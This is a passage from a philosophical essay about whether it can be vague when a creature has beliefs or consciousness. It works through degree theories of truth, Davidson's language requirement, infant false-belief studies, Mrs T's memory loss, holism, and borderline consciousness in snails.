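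The location problem is that nothing seems to put the lines at 400 and 600 rather than elsewhere. Smith replies that no single set of degrees is the right one. Our use of "has beliefs" fits many sets, so he calls his theory *fuzzy plurivaluationism*. One set might rise steadily from 0 at number 400 to 1 at number 600, and another from 0 at number 390 to 1 at number 620. Number 500 has degree 0.5 on the first set and about 0.48 on the second.

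This deals with the false precision too, but it brings Smith closer to supervaluationism than he might seem. Both now consider many interpretations of the same word, but Smith's change smoothly while the supervaluationist's jump from false to true. Smith also has to say which sets of degrees are acceptable. According to Williams, Smith thinks that "acceptable" has no unique correct boundary but isn't vague. Williams doubts that this is enough, because semantic theories of real languages use ordinary vague words to explain what words mean, so the problem would come back in those theories.

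### Where would the numbers come from?

For "tall", height at least fixes the order of the degrees. If Tek is taller than Tim, then "Tek is tall" can't be less true than "Tim is tall". That rules out most ways of assigning the degrees, though it doesn't settle whether a man of five foot eleven is tall to degree 0.5 or 0.6. The ancestors' degrees were based on their place in the line, which isn't what makes anyone a believer. The degree should have gone down at number 487 if she was duller than her mother, and gone up by more than 0.005 per generation if evolution was quick for a while.

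To correct the figures we would need to know what to measure, and believing involves several abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example of two patches, one closer to red in hue and the other more saturated, where there may be no answer to which is redder. Suppose number 500 remembers things for an hour but uses her memories only to find food, while a distant cousin remembers for five minutes but uses her memories for anything. Any two numbers from 0 to 1 are either equal or one is larger, so "has beliefs" must be equally true of both or truer of one. If it were equally true of both, adding a minute to the cousin's memory should make her the clearer believer, which is hard to believe.

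Smith thinks this kind of vagueness is in the world, so that a thing can have a property to an intermediate degree. The right number for ancestor 500 would then be the degree to which she has the property of having beliefs. Williams thinks the numbers could just as well reflect how we use the word "belief". But usage doesn't determine them in any simple way. If half of a group of well-informed people say that ancestor 500 has beliefs, the group may be divided because only some of them agree with Davidson about what belief requires. Fermüller adds that competent speakers who know all the facts may accept or reject a borderline sentence, and that most linguists explain this without degrees of truth.

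Decock and Douven (2017) point out that Edgington never says where her verities come from. They suggest that verities may derive from how our concepts relate to one another, in a theory that represents concepts spatially. This is easiest to imagine for colours, where a shade can lie between clear reds and clear oranges. For belief, someone would first have to decide which abilities are the dimensions of the space and how to weigh differences in memory against differences in reasoning. The degree to which it is true that ancestor number 500 has beliefs would vary between reasonable choices.

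A degree theorist could instead start from particular beliefs. Suppose "number 500 believes there is food here" and "number 500 believes there is something good here" each have degree 0.5, and no other attribution has a higher degree. By Łukasiewicz's rule, "number 500 has at least one belief" also has degree 0.5. Edgington's rules allow the claim that she has at least one of these two beliefs any verity from 0.5 to 1, depending on how the two attributions are related. So even if we knew how true each attribution was, the two theories could assign different degrees of truth to the claim that number 500 is a believer.

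### Number 500 in three theories

The table uses the same suppositions as before: an epistemicist's cutoff at number 512, a supervaluationist's cutoffs from 401 to 600, and degrees of truth that rise from number 400 to number 600.

| Sentence | Epistemicism | Supervaluationism | Degrees: Łukasiewicz | Degrees: Edgington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number 500 has beliefs | False, but nobody can know it | Neither true nor false | 0.5 | 0.5 |
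| She has beliefs or she doesn't | True | True | 0.5 | 1 |
| She has beliefs and she doesn't | False | False | 0.5 | 0 |
| There was a first believer | True | True | 0.5 | 1 |

Someone who knew everything about number 500's brain and behaviour would still hesitate over whether she has beliefs. An epistemicist thinks this person is missing the fact that number 500 has no beliefs. A supervaluationist thinks there is no such fact to miss. A degree theorist thinks it is half-true that she has beliefs, and that someone who says so has left nothing out.

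That last answer would be more attractive if we could tell that it should be a half. The degree theory seems right that number 520 is closer to being a clear believer than number 480, but a supervaluationist can say that without numerical degrees of truth. Number 520 has beliefs on every sharpening on which number 480 does, and on some others. If neither of two creatures is ahead of the other in this way, as with number 500 and her cousin, the supervaluationist doesn't have to rank them.

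## A growing child: when does thought begin?

At a week old, Ella cries when she is hungry and turns towards a touch on her cheek, but few people would say she has beliefs. On her fifth birthday, she believes that her cake is chocolate, that her cousin is late and that dragons aren't real. Unlike the series of a thousand ancestors, this one follows a single person, over about 1,800 days. If she had no beliefs on the first day and some on the last, the least number principle implies that there was a first day on which she had any. It would be strange if her first belief had a date, like her first tooth, and her parents had simply missed it.

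### Davidson's argument from surprise

Davidson, in *Rational Animals*, begins by comparing a week-old infant with a snail. Neither has beliefs, he says, but the infant will probably come to have them. His main argument that a creature needs language in order to think has two steps:

1. To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of belief.
2. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have language.

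Davidson supports the first step with an example. A man believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. Something could startle him even if he had no beliefs, but to be *surprised* he has to notice that what he believed was false, and that is a belief about a belief. Davidson claims that nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without sometimes being surprised in this way, though he doesn't claim that we think about our beliefs whenever we have them.

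The second step is about how anyone gets the idea of being wrong. People who talk to each other clearly have it, because they can disagree about the same thing, such as whether the animal in the garden is a cat. Davidson uses an analogy to suggest that talking to others may be the only way to get it. A woman bolted to the ground could tell what direction a tree was in, but not how far away it was. If she could move, she could look at it from two places and work out the distance. Two people who talk about the tree are like the two places. Together they can think of it as something that is a certain way whatever either of them believes. But Davidson admits he can't prove that language is the only source of this idea: "I confess I do not know how to show this."

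If both steps are right, Ella has no beliefs until she has language. But no child acquires language on a particular day. At one, Ella says "dog" when the dog comes in. Davidson thinks first words like this mean no more than "cheese" would mean if we trained a mouse to say it. In a later essay, *The Emergence of Thought*, he describes simple languages with only names and predicates, richer ones that add words like "and" and "not", and languages like ours, which also have "some" and "all". He associates thought with this last kind and says reaching it requires a leap. But the leap is between kinds of language, and a child could still make it slowly. Ella may say "all gone" long before she can tell whether all the dogs in a picture are wearing hats. So even Davidson's demanding requirement would probably give her a borderline period, though later than most people would expect. He says his view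 "does not mean that there are not borderline cases", although he thinks the difference between having some beliefs and having none is dramatic.

### Are we short of words?

We can describe a newborn in the language of neurology and a five-year-old in the language of belief and desire, but Davidson says in *The Emergence of Thought* that "what we lack is a way of describing what is in between". This could mean that we lack the words, or that the child's state is itself peculiar.

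Davidson says that physics could in principle describe every stage of the process. But he thinks we can't match physical descriptions with mental ones, so a complete physical record of Ella's first five years would not explain how thought emerged. The gap he sees is in our concepts, not in the facts. Inventing a new word wouldn't be enough to fill it. Suppose we say that Ella, at ten months, "blieves" that her rabbit is under the blanket. We learn nothing from this until we know whether someone who blieves this will look under the blanket, or will stop looking for the rabbit elsewhere. In his lecture notes *Davidson's Challenge*, Butterfill agrees that the problem isn't merely one of terminology. We usually assume that a person either knows a thing or doesn't, and that someone who knows it can also act on it. He thinks that infants don't fit this pattern, and that we need new conceptual tools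 to describe them.

A state that comes between two others needn't be a borderline case of either. A mule is in some ways between a horse and a donkey, but it is clearly neither. If infants have a special kind of state that functions in some ways like belief, Ella at ten months might clearly have such states and clearly have no beliefs. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, allows that some experiments with infants may reveal only "something like proto-beliefs". Davidson describes the early stages as those before concepts like belief have "clear application", which could mean either that Ella is a borderline believer or that her states are of another kind.

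Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *On Certainty* that when we first begin to believe anything, we believe a whole system of propositions, and he added: "Light dawns gradually over the whole." Davidson also thinks that beliefs come in large numbers, a claim we will test with the case of a failing memory. Beliefs that arrive together can still arrive gradually. Ella's first beliefs could all be borderline at the same time, like the village's shells while they were becoming money. We need evidence about children to know whether their minds develop in this way.

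### The rabbit under the blanket

Rakoczy (2010), in *From Thought to Language to Thought*, reviews what infants can do before they can talk, or while they have only a few words. Some of the main changes are these:

| Age | What infants begin to do |
|---|---|
| About 8 months | Look behind a screen for a hidden toy; move an obstacle out of the way to reach something |
| 10 to 12 months | Go on searching a box after finding one toy, if they earlier saw two different toys, one at a time, at the box |
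| About 18 months | Search three containers in turn for a toy that someone has moved around out of sight; touch their own face to remove a mark they see in a mirror |

At eight months, Ella pulls away a blanket and grabs the rabbit underneath. The simplest explanation is that she wanted the rabbit and believed it was there. But her behaviour fits only part of the usual pattern of belief. Jean Piaget, who began this research, noticed that a baby who has found a toy several times in one place will often look there again, even after watching someone hide it somewhere else. Experiments that measure how long babies look at things suggest that they are sensitive to the continued existence of hidden objects well before they search for them.

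Schwitzgebel's account of belief leads us to expect this unevenness, and he applied it to children in a 1999 article, *Gradual Belief Change in Children*. If believing that the rabbit is under the blanket consists of many dispositions, a child may acquire some of them months before others. There may then be no exact age at which children start to believe that hidden things still exist. An older child who was in between about one matter would still clearly believe many other things, but Ella, at eight months, may not clearly believe anything. If so, she is probably a borderline believer, unless, like the dog barking up the tree, she clearly has at least one of several beliefs that are each borderline.

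The ages in the table don't by themselves show that any child changes gradually. If a hundred babies each began searching for hidden toys overnight, but on different days spread over three months, a graph of how many babies search would still rise smoothly. Better evidence for gradual change is that the same baby can succeed when the hiding is simple and fail when it is slightly harder. Rakoczy notes that infants' ability to keep track of hidden objects is limited when it first appears, and that they don't fully master it until about 18 months.

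### Where will Maxi look?

Psychologists have run many experiments to find out when children begin to understand that other people can have false beliefs. A child might have beliefs long before she can think about anyone's beliefs, just as she can digest milk without knowing that she has a stomach. So these experiments show when belief begins only if Davidson is right that believers need the concept of belief.

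In the standard test, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard. While he is out, his mother moves it to a different cupboard. The experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look when he comes back. Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson combined the results of 178 studies of this kind in 2001. At two and a half, children gave the wrong answer more than 80 per cent of the time, so they weren't guessing. They were right about half the time at three years and eight months, and more often after that.

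In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-old infants could pass a false-belief test that didn't require words. The infants watched a woman hide a toy in one of two boxes, then saw the toy move to the other box while she couldn't see it. They looked longer if she reached into the box where the toy really was, as if they expected her to act on her false belief. Other researchers tracked children's eyes to see where they expected somebody to reach.

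Attempts to repeat such findings have often failed. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) found no sign in looking times that 18-month-olds expect people to act on false beliefs, although two-year-olds did respond to whether somebody was ignorant of something. Kulke and colleagues (2018) repeated four well-known eye-tracking tests and reliably reproduced only one result, which disappeared when they controlled for other possible explanations. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds several kinds of test and couldn't reproduce the results that relied on eye-tracking or on interaction with an adult. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) reports another failure, but concludes that the test can't measure two-year-olds' grasp of false beliefs, not that they lack it.

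Some successes may have simpler explanations. Kaltefleiter and colleagues (2022) gave children aged two to four two versions of a false-belief test, and the children did better than chance on one and worse than chance on the other. Grosse Wiesmann, Friederici and colleagues (2018) followed a group of children over time and found that they looked in the right place only from the age of four, and only when the person in the test believed the object was where it had last been. A child could pass by looking at the object's last location, without thinking about anyone's beliefs.

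There is also evidence on the other side. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, showed toddlers a character who wanted a particular toy and others who could help by opening a box. If the helpers hadn't seen the toy move, the toddlers preferred the one who opened the box where it used to be. They seemed to judge the helper by what she was trying to do.

ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run infant experiments together, tried an easier question with far more participants. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* reports results from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. The researchers tested whether people look in different places depending on whether a character knows something. The adults did, but the toddlers didn't show the pattern the researchers had predicted. It is unclear whether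 the toddlers lacked the ability or the test failed to bring it out. The study didn't test false beliefs, so it doesn't show that toddlers can't understand them. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) conclude from ten years of the network's research that some infant findings replicate well and others don't, and that larger samples alone can't fix the limitations of the methods.

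### Does a believer need the concept of belief?

Roskies argues that if having the concept of belief means being able to pass tests like Maxi's, Davidson's view faces a problem whatever the experiments show. If children acquire the concept at about four, Davidson's argument implies that a two-year-old who says "I think the ball is under the bed" has no beliefs, which is very hard to accept. If infants have the concept before they can talk, it doesn't depend on language, contrary to Davidson's view. Since Roskies wrote in 2015, the failed replications have made it more doubtful that infants pass such tests. But they also make it more likely that talking two-year-olds lack the concept, which leaves Davidson with the first problem.

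Davidson may mean something less demanding, such as a grasp that things can be different from how one takes them to be. Roskies replies that infants too young to talk can already be surprised. In an experiment by Karen Wynn, five-month-olds saw two toys go behind a screen, one after the other. They looked longer if there was only one toy when the screen came down. This result doesn't seem enough to answer Davidson, who distinguished surprise from being startled. A cash machine can detect that a PIN doesn't match without having any idea of error. Similarly, the infants probably expected two toys, but they may not have realised that they had been wrong.

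But the more surprise requires, the less obvious it is that every believer must be capable of it. At eighteen months, Ella looks for her rabbit in one container, doesn't find it, and tries the next. She has learned from what she saw, whether or not she thought "I was wrong". Pompe-Alama (2015), in *Crediting Animals with the Ability to Think*, asks whether believing something requires the concept of belief. Davidson thinks it does, because beliefs can be true or false and a believer must be aware of this. It isn't clear why this awareness is necessary. People can speak ungrammatically without the concept of grammar, and a child could similarly have false beliefs without the concept of falsehood.

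We can read Davidson more charitably. He says at one point that his considerations suggest only that "there probably can't be much thought without language", and he accepts that we are justified in explaining what dogs do in terms of beliefs, because we have no better general method. On this reading, his arguments limit what we can *confirm*. Many different sets of beliefs would explain Ella's behaviour at ten months equally well, and she can't yet tell us which is right. When she learns to talk, our evidence improves, but she may have had beliefs all along. This view is more plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with *The Emergence of Thought*, where he says outright that dogs have no beliefs.

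Even on the charitable reading, Ella may be a borderline believer at ten months. Davidson also assumes that an observer in good enough conditions can tell what someone believes. If no observer could tell whether she has any beliefs, however much they knew about her, then by his assumption there may be nothing further to find out. Her case would then differ from that of the boy whose mother can't tell by looking whether he is obese, which is one of ordinary ignorance.

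### When was the borderline period?

Rakoczy complains that philosophers who make thought depend on language leave no room for half-formed minds. That is a little unfair to Davidson, who uses the phrase "half-formed minds" himself and says we need not be dogmatic about where thought begins. But Rakoczy seems right that we should start with what infants can do. Pérez similarly thinks, in *Is Thought Without Language Possible?*, that Davidson's concept of thought is useful for questions about knowledge but unsuited to explaining how thought emerges.

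Different theories put the border at different ages. Jerry Fodor held that all thinking uses an inborn inner language. If so, Ella may have had beliefs at birth, and the border would fall in the months before, while her brain was growing. If a believer only has to keep track of things and use what she has learned to get what she wants, the border probably falls in Ella's first year or soon after. On Davidson's strict view, it would fall later, while she was learning to talk.

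On each of these views, a borderline period is more plausible than a sharp start. As with the ancestors, a sharp start would need a single decisive ability that worked well enough from its first day. The experiments don't rule that out, since they compare groups of children at ages weeks or months apart. But the abilities that seem relevant to belief appear at different ages, and at least some are unreliable at first. Even the first tooth was less sudden than the diary date suggests, because for a day or two Ella's father could feel an edge that her mother couldn't see.

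## A woman losing her memory: can a creature have only a few beliefs?

Unlike Ella, some people come to have fewer beliefs over time. Stephen Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, describes a woman he calls Mrs T, who worked for his family when he was a child. As a young woman she followed politics closely, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. She still often told the story in her sixties. In her seventies she began to forget recent things, such as where she had left her knitting. Later she couldn't say how the Senate differs from the House, or who George Washington was.

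A few weeks before the woman died, Stich asked her what had happened to McKinley, and she answered that he was assassinated. But she didn't know whether he was alive or dead. She couldn't say what an assassination is, whether it kills people, or what dying is. When Stich asked whether she remembered what had happened to McKinley, she said, "Oh, yes. He was assassinated."

Almost everyone Stich has asked thinks that Mrs T no longer believed this. To keep the case simple, he supposes that she had lost only memories and could still reason as well as ever. He uses her case against a theory on which beliefs are sentences stored in the brain, and which belief a sentence is depends on the effects it would have in combination with other sentences. If her other memories came back, her sentence about McKinley would interact with them just as it used to, so the theory implies that she still has the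 same belief. Stich concludes that, as we ordinarily think of belief, what she believes also depends on which other beliefs she actually has. *Belief holism* is the more general claim that having any one belief requires having many others.

### One memory at a time

Suppose that at 70 Mrs T has 100 beliefs that bear on McKinley's assassination, and that she loses one a month. She first forgets that it happened in Buffalo, then that Theodore Roosevelt became president afterwards. Much later she forgets that McKinley was president, and near the end she forgets that assassinations are killings and that dead people stay dead. She clearly believes that McKinley was assassinated when she has all 100 beliefs, and if Stich's informants are right, she clearly doesn't when she has none. It is hard to accept that she stopped believing it in one particular month.

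The steps aren't equal, though. Forgetting that assassinations are killings matters far more than forgetting Buffalo, so perhaps that is when she stopped believing that McKinley was assassinated. But if she had forgotten this first, she would still have remembered that a man shot McKinley, that he died of it and that the country mourned. She might have been unable to define "assassinated" while still using it for the right sort of event. No single memory seems decisive regardless of the order in which she forgets. Important memories also fade gradually. She may know what an assassination is in the morning and not in the evening, or know it only when somebody gives her a hint.

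Stich says that asking what content her belief had instead makes no sense until somebody defines "content". We describe other people's beliefs with sentences of our own, and we may have no sentence that fits hers, even a general one such as "something terrible happened to McKinley".

In *Staving Off Catastrophe*, Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991) compare having a particular belief to being an echidna, a spiny mammal that lays eggs. No ancestor stands out as the first echidna, but "echidna" is still a useful word in biology. They also distinguish the degree to which someone has a belief from how confident they are in it. Mrs T illustrates the difference, because she was as sure as ever that McKinley was assassinated, but her grasp of what that meant had faded.

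Beliefs can also fade when memory is intact. Stich imagines nine men, Dave 1 to Dave 9, who keep all their stored sentences but suddenly lose some of their ability to reason, each more than the last. Dave 1 can no longer link two conditionals. He accepts that if his wife works late she won't feed the dog, and that if she doesn't feed the dog he must, but he doesn't conclude that he must feed the dog if she works late. Dave 8 can't use *modus ponens*. He says that if it is raining he should take his umbrella, finds out that it is raining, and doesn't conclude that he should take it. Stich is strongly inclined to say that Dave 8 no longer believes the conditional, but he doesn't say which Dave is the first to lose such beliefs. He says only that it becomes less and less natural to describe the men's beliefs as we did before.

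But we don't apply the same standard to every creature. Stich also mentions a Christmas turkey that runs towards the man who is about to kill it, believing that it is about to be fed. Nobody finds it awkward to say that the turkey believes this, although Dave 8 probably reasons more like us than the turkey does. Perhaps we expect less of the turkey because a belief about being fed is simpler than one expressed by an "if … then" sentence.

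### What is left when McKinley is gone

Mrs T may have stopped believing that McKinley was assassinated, but she clearly still had beliefs. She told Stich that she used to know what an assassination was, so she had a belief about her own past. To find out when she would stop believing *anything*, we would also have to remove her beliefs about herself, her visitor and the room.

Forgetting alone might never get her to that point. If her eyes and her reasoning still worked, she would look up, see a man in a chair, and seem to believe that there was one. Davidson's holism implies that this couldn't be her only belief. His argument in *Rational Animals* goes roughly like this:

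1. A believer always believes something in particular, such as that there is a man in the chair.
2. A state is the belief that there is a man in the chair only because of its place among many other beliefs, for instance about men and chairs.
3. Those other beliefs also depend on their places among many others.
4. Therefore, nothing has only one belief, or only a few.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Davidson says that a belief needs a dense network of other beliefs. If it needed only some others, a creature could have just three beliefs, each supported by the other two. To believe that a cat went up an oak tree, someone needs general beliefs, such as that cats can climb, and particular ones, such as that the cat she saw running a moment ago is still nearby. She also has to get the logic mostly right, because a thought's logical relations to other thoughts partly make it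 the thought it is. Davidson therefore thinks that nobody's beliefs could be radically incoherent. In *Davidson's Holism*, Malpas quotes him as saying that his holism is "mainly a logical constraint", though Malpas develops it into something broader.

Davidson doesn't think there is a fixed list of beliefs that everyone who thinks about trees must have. In an earlier essay, *Thought and Talk*, he similarly says that someone who wonders whether a gun is loaded must have many beliefs about guns, such as that they are weapons and lasting physical objects, but he declines to say exactly which. He also asks whether some of the ancients really believed that the earth was flat, or were thinking about the earth at all, since they didn't know that it is one of several bodies going round a star. He says the question doesn't need an answer. Without a fixed list, there will be people like Mrs T who have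 some of the network of beliefs, but it will be unclear whether they have enough of it.

### How many is many?

Davidson doesn't say how many beliefs a believer needs. If the minimum were exactly 50, Mrs T would lose her last beliefs in a very strange way. Losing one of her last 50 would destroy the other 49 at the same moment. Ella would have to acquire her first 50 beliefs all at once, which may be why holism seems to imply a sudden start.

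But the village's shells became money together without doing so on a particular day, and beliefs could start in the same way. Suppose that states that might be beliefs are beliefs if a creature has enough of them, suitably connected, and that any number from 30 to 60 is an acceptable threshold for "enough". A creature with 40 such states has 40 beliefs if the threshold is from 30 to 40, and none if it is from 41 to 60. No acceptable threshold gives it exactly one belief, or 39. So a supervaluationist can say that it is true that the creature has either 40 beliefs or none, but neither true nor false that it has any.

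So the claim that beliefs arrive all together is partly right, because however we draw the line between having beliefs and lacking them, the first beliefs come as a group. It doesn't follow that they arrive at a definite moment. The difference Davidson calls dramatic may just be the large difference between clear believers and clear non-believers.

Counting beliefs is also harder than the example suggests. If an animal remembers ten places where it hid food, it may have ten beliefs. If we also count a belief about which place in each pair is nearer, that adds 45, for a total of 55. Both ways of counting seem reasonable, so an exact minimum number of beliefs would be hard to defend even if everybody agreed on what the animal remembers.

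A creature may not have to acquire its beliefs all at once. The philosopher Fabrice Pataut defends a holism about meaning that ranks sentences by their logical complexity. If beliefs have a similar order, the belief that there is food here may depend on other simple beliefs but not on complicated ones, such as the belief that everything in the box was there yesterday. A creature could then have a small group of simple beliefs long before it had anything like Davidson's dense network.

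### Some others, these others or all the others

In 1992, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore published *Holism: A Shopper's Guide*, a book attacking arguments for holism. Ludwig sets out their main definitions in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?* (1993). A property is *anatomic* if nothing can have it unless something else has it too. Ludwig's example is being a letter of an alphabet, since a symbol is a letter only as part of a set. A property is *holistic* if nothing can have it unless lots of other things do. Atomists, including Fodor, deny that having a content is even anatomic. They think someone could have just one belief, as Bilgrami explains in *Reference and Naturalism*.

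Fodor and Lepore point out that "this belief needs another belief" can mean two things:

- Whoever believes p must also believe something else, whatever it is.
- There is some particular q that whoever believes p must also believe.

The first claim doesn't imply the second. You need an opponent to play chess, but you don't need any particular opponent. If believing that McKinley was assassinated requires believing that assassinations are killings, then Mrs T lost her belief about McKinley when she lost the one about assassinations, however much else she remembered. If it only requires some other belief, she could have kept it to the end, since she still believed that she used to know more. The different orders of forgetting suggest that she needed enough of the relevant beliefs but no particular one.

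A well-known argument is meant to show that no position in between is stable:

1. Some of Mrs T's other beliefs help to make her belief about McKinley what it is.
2. There is no principled difference between the beliefs that do this and the rest.
3. Therefore, all her other beliefs help to make it what it is.

Many holists accept the second premise because they agree with Quine that no sharp line separates truths about meaning from truths about the world. Fodor found the conclusion intolerable and rejected the first premise. According to *Coping with informational atomism* (Jacob, 2020), he thought that holism led to relativism and threatened the idea that psychology has laws. In the most extreme version of holism, as Ludwig describes it, the content of each thought depends on the contents of all the others. Two people could then share one thought only if they shared all of them, and nobody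 could learn anything without changing every thought they had. Mrs T would have lost her original belief that McKinley was assassinated when she forgot where her knitting was. Ludwig thinks this version contradicts itself and doubts that anyone has seriously held it.

The argument from "some" to "all" is very like a sorites. If "principled" in the second premise just means "sharp", the premise is plausible but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the lack of a sharp line between tall and short doesn't make everyone tall. If it means that there is no real difference at all, the premise is hard to believe, because forgetting that assassinations are killings plainly affects Mrs T's belief about McKinley more than forgetting her knitting does. Yen (2017) suggests that people who want to stop at "some" need a difference in kind between the connections that matter and those that don't, but it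 isn't clear why a large difference in importance wouldn't be enough. *Atomism Pluralism and Conceptual Content* (2020) also denies that this argument establishes atomism.

Fodor also objected to the idea that people can more or less share a belief. Two opera lovers both say that Maria Callas was a better singer than Renata Tebaldi, but only one of them thinks that a certain radio presenter's opinion is evidence for it. Fodor argues that if sharing a belief comes in degrees, somebody must have the belief fully, and that if holism is true, we have no way to choose between the two. Jones and colleagues answer that we don't have to choose. Their holism requires only that the surrounding beliefs be similar, and the two opera lovers' beliefs are similar enough despite one disagreement about a radio presenter. This seems right, since two men can both be clearly bald without either being the perfect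 example of baldness.

### Simple minds

If belief needed as much background as Davidson suggests, very few animals would have any beliefs. In *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, Glock (2000) concludes that none of Davidson's arguments, including the one from holism, rules out simple thoughts in animals. Glock defends a position between denying animals all thoughts and holding that their thoughts differ from ours only in degree. He admits that it is somewhat awkward to say what a dog thinks, because our words have connections that go far beyond anything the dog does. "Tree" is connected to "root", "leaf" and "timber", and perhaps nothing in the dog's mind corresponds to these. But that may only show that our description of the dog's thought is too rich. The thought could need a much smaller background, for instance that the cat was here and that cats go up things like this.

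Peter Carruthers goes further and credits even navigating insects with beliefs and desires. He judges by how a creature's mind is organised. Some of its states must carry information, others must set goals, and the two kinds must combine to guide what the creature does. An insect could meet this condition with very little information.

Even on a view like this, it is doubtful that a single state could be a belief by itself. A creature might have only one inner state, which always makes it turn left. We could call that state a belief that there is food on the left or an urge to turn left, and nothing the creature does would favour either description. If the same state makes it turn left when hungry, and right when full and looking for somewhere quiet, "food on the left" begins to fit better. This is a good reason to think that a creature needs other states to have a belief. But some of those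 states can be goals rather than beliefs, and a handful may be enough.

These views also differ on when Mrs T would stop being a believer. If she had no memories at all, but was awake, thirsty and reaching for a glass of water, Carruthers could say that she believes there is water in front of her. Davidson would have to say that she doesn't, unless enough of her old network of beliefs had survived for the belief to be about water.

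### Does holism imply a sharp start?

| What having one belief requires | Smallest possible mind | What it suggests about the start of believing |
|---|---|---|
| No other beliefs (atomism) | One belief | Neither a sharp start nor borderline cases |
| Some other belief or other | Two beliefs | Neither |
| Certain particular beliefs | Depends on the list | A sharp start, but only if one of those beliefs starts sharply |
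| Many others, with no list | No exact number | Borderline cases |
| Many others, all of which affect its content | No exact number | Borderline cases |

Atomism allows a creature to go straight from no beliefs to one, but this doesn't guarantee a sharp start, because it can be unclear whether a state is a belief. If beliefs are stored sentences, as Fodor thinks, a sentence could be half written or half erased. Requiring at least two beliefs sets a precise number, but it may still be unclear whether an infant's first two candidates are beliefs.

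A list of required beliefs is more promising for someone who wants belief to have a sharp start. Davidson's further claim that every believer has the concept of belief adds a requirement of this kind. A child who met every other requirement would become a believer when she acquired that concept. But if she grasped only gradually that she could be wrong, she would become a believer just as gradually.

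The extreme version in the last row implies that particular beliefs end sharply, since losing any belief changes all the others, but it doesn't imply a sharp line between believers and non-believers. When Mrs T forgets her knitting, she exchanges one large set of beliefs for another and is as much a believer as before. Ludwig's definition still requires a thinker to have "very many" thoughts, which is as vague as Davidson's "many".

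## A garden snail: can it be vague whether something is conscious?

A garden snail pulls in its tentacles when something touches them and puts them out again a moment later. Philosophers who ask whether it feels anything usually have *phenomenal consciousness* in mind. A creature is conscious in this sense if, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be that creature. There is nothing it is like to be a pebble, but there is something it is like to feel a pinch on the back of the hand or to picture a friend's face.

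Someone could accept everything so far about borderline believers and still think the snail can't be a borderline case of consciousness. She might say that it either feels something or doesn't, even if nobody ever finds out which. If her reasons are good, they may apply to belief as well.

Her claim is stronger than it may sound. Everyone agrees that we are ignorant about snails and that experiences can be faint. In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon also accepts that it can be vague whether an experience is a pain or a tickle, since it is an experience either way. He denies only that a creature could ever be a borderline case of having any experience at all.

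### A light that is on or off

Simon compares asking whether a creature is conscious to asking whether a light is on. A light may be very dim, but if it shines at all, it is on. Colin McGinn makes the same comparison, and *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness* (Chin, 2015) examines his argument in detail. McGinn thinks that life emerged gradually from lifeless matter, with bacteria as borderline cases, but that consciousness must have begun like "a sudden switching on of a light", however narrow the first beam was. His reason is that we can't imagine the position of a creature for whom it is indeterminate whether it has an inner life.

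Chin objects that McGinn confuses having borderline cases with coming in degrees. John Searle, for example, thinks consciousness comes in degrees but has a sharp boundary, like a light with a dimmer and an on/off switch. Chin also finds McGinn inconsistent. McGinn says elsewhere that we can't conceive of a physical explanation of consciousness, but he attributes this to the limits of the human mind and doesn't conclude that consciousness isn't physical. By the same reasoning, our failure to imagine borderline consciousness need not show that there isn't any.

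McGinn himself ends by calling the all-or-nothing character of consciousness an intuition, which a theory should either respect or say something about. It seems right to treat the comparison with a light the same way, as a description of how consciousness seems to us. Anyone who thinks the snail could be a borderline case should explain why consciousness seems all-or-nothing.

### Where would the light come on?

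Schwitzgebel argues for borderline consciousness by elimination. Of the four possible answers, he sets aside the views that nothing is conscious and that everything is, which leaves a sharp boundary or borderline cases. He addresses people who think consciousness depends on ordinary processes in brains or similar systems, and points out that nearly all their theories base it on something that comes in degrees. According to global workspace theories, for instance, information is conscious when it is available to many parts of the mind at once, such as memory, speech and planning. Even a snail's nerves share enough information to coordinate its whole body, but it is unclear whether that is enough sharing for consciousness. Other theories require flexible learning, or a memory that bridges the gap between two events, which raises the question of how flexible the learning must be or how long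 the memory must last.

One small change might have a large effect, as with the two groups of nerve cells. Water cools by a few degrees without changing much and then freezes, and perhaps a nervous system likewise becomes conscious when it gains one last connection. Schwitzgebel replies that water doesn't freeze in an instant. Anyone who thinks borderline consciousness is impossible has to rule out even a millisecond of it, and ordinary brain processes are never that sharp.

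He adds that many properties of water change together when it freezes, so that we can cut a block out of it or rest a coin on it. If consciousness began in the same way, we would expect memory, attention and behaviour to change together too, but the evidence doesn't show that this always happens. People dream in several stages of sleep, so waking up isn't when experience starts. Under anaesthetic, different brain networks change at different times. Animals' abilities also form something close to a continuum. If consciousness began suddenly while everything else changed slowly, as a defender of the sharp boundary could say, becoming conscious would make hardly any difference to what a creature does, and we couldn't tell from our usual evidence when it happened.

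Another possibility is that consciousness begins sharply but on a tiny scale. Someone with one penny has some money, unlike someone with nothing, though neither can buy anything. Similarly, a field of vision could shrink to a grey dot before disappearing. Schwitzgebel asks which animal would experience only the dot. A snail's senses are much richer than that, so if it is conscious at all, we would expect its experience to be richer too. The same is true of simpler animals, and the search for one simple enough ends with something like a thermostat. David Chalmers followed this reasoning to the conclusion that consciousness is everywhere.

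This objection isn't decisive. If researchers flash a picture for 30 milliseconds and then cover it with another, people usually don't consciously see it, but it can still affect what they do later. A snail might use nearly all of its senses unconsciously in the same way and have only a tiny amount of conscious experience. Schwitzgebel would find that odd, but he hasn't shown that it is impossible. He says he intends his case against sharp boundaries as a reason to expect borderline cases unless we find evidence of sudden changes in exactly the right places, and the case is strongest when read that way.

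### What would a borderline experience be like?

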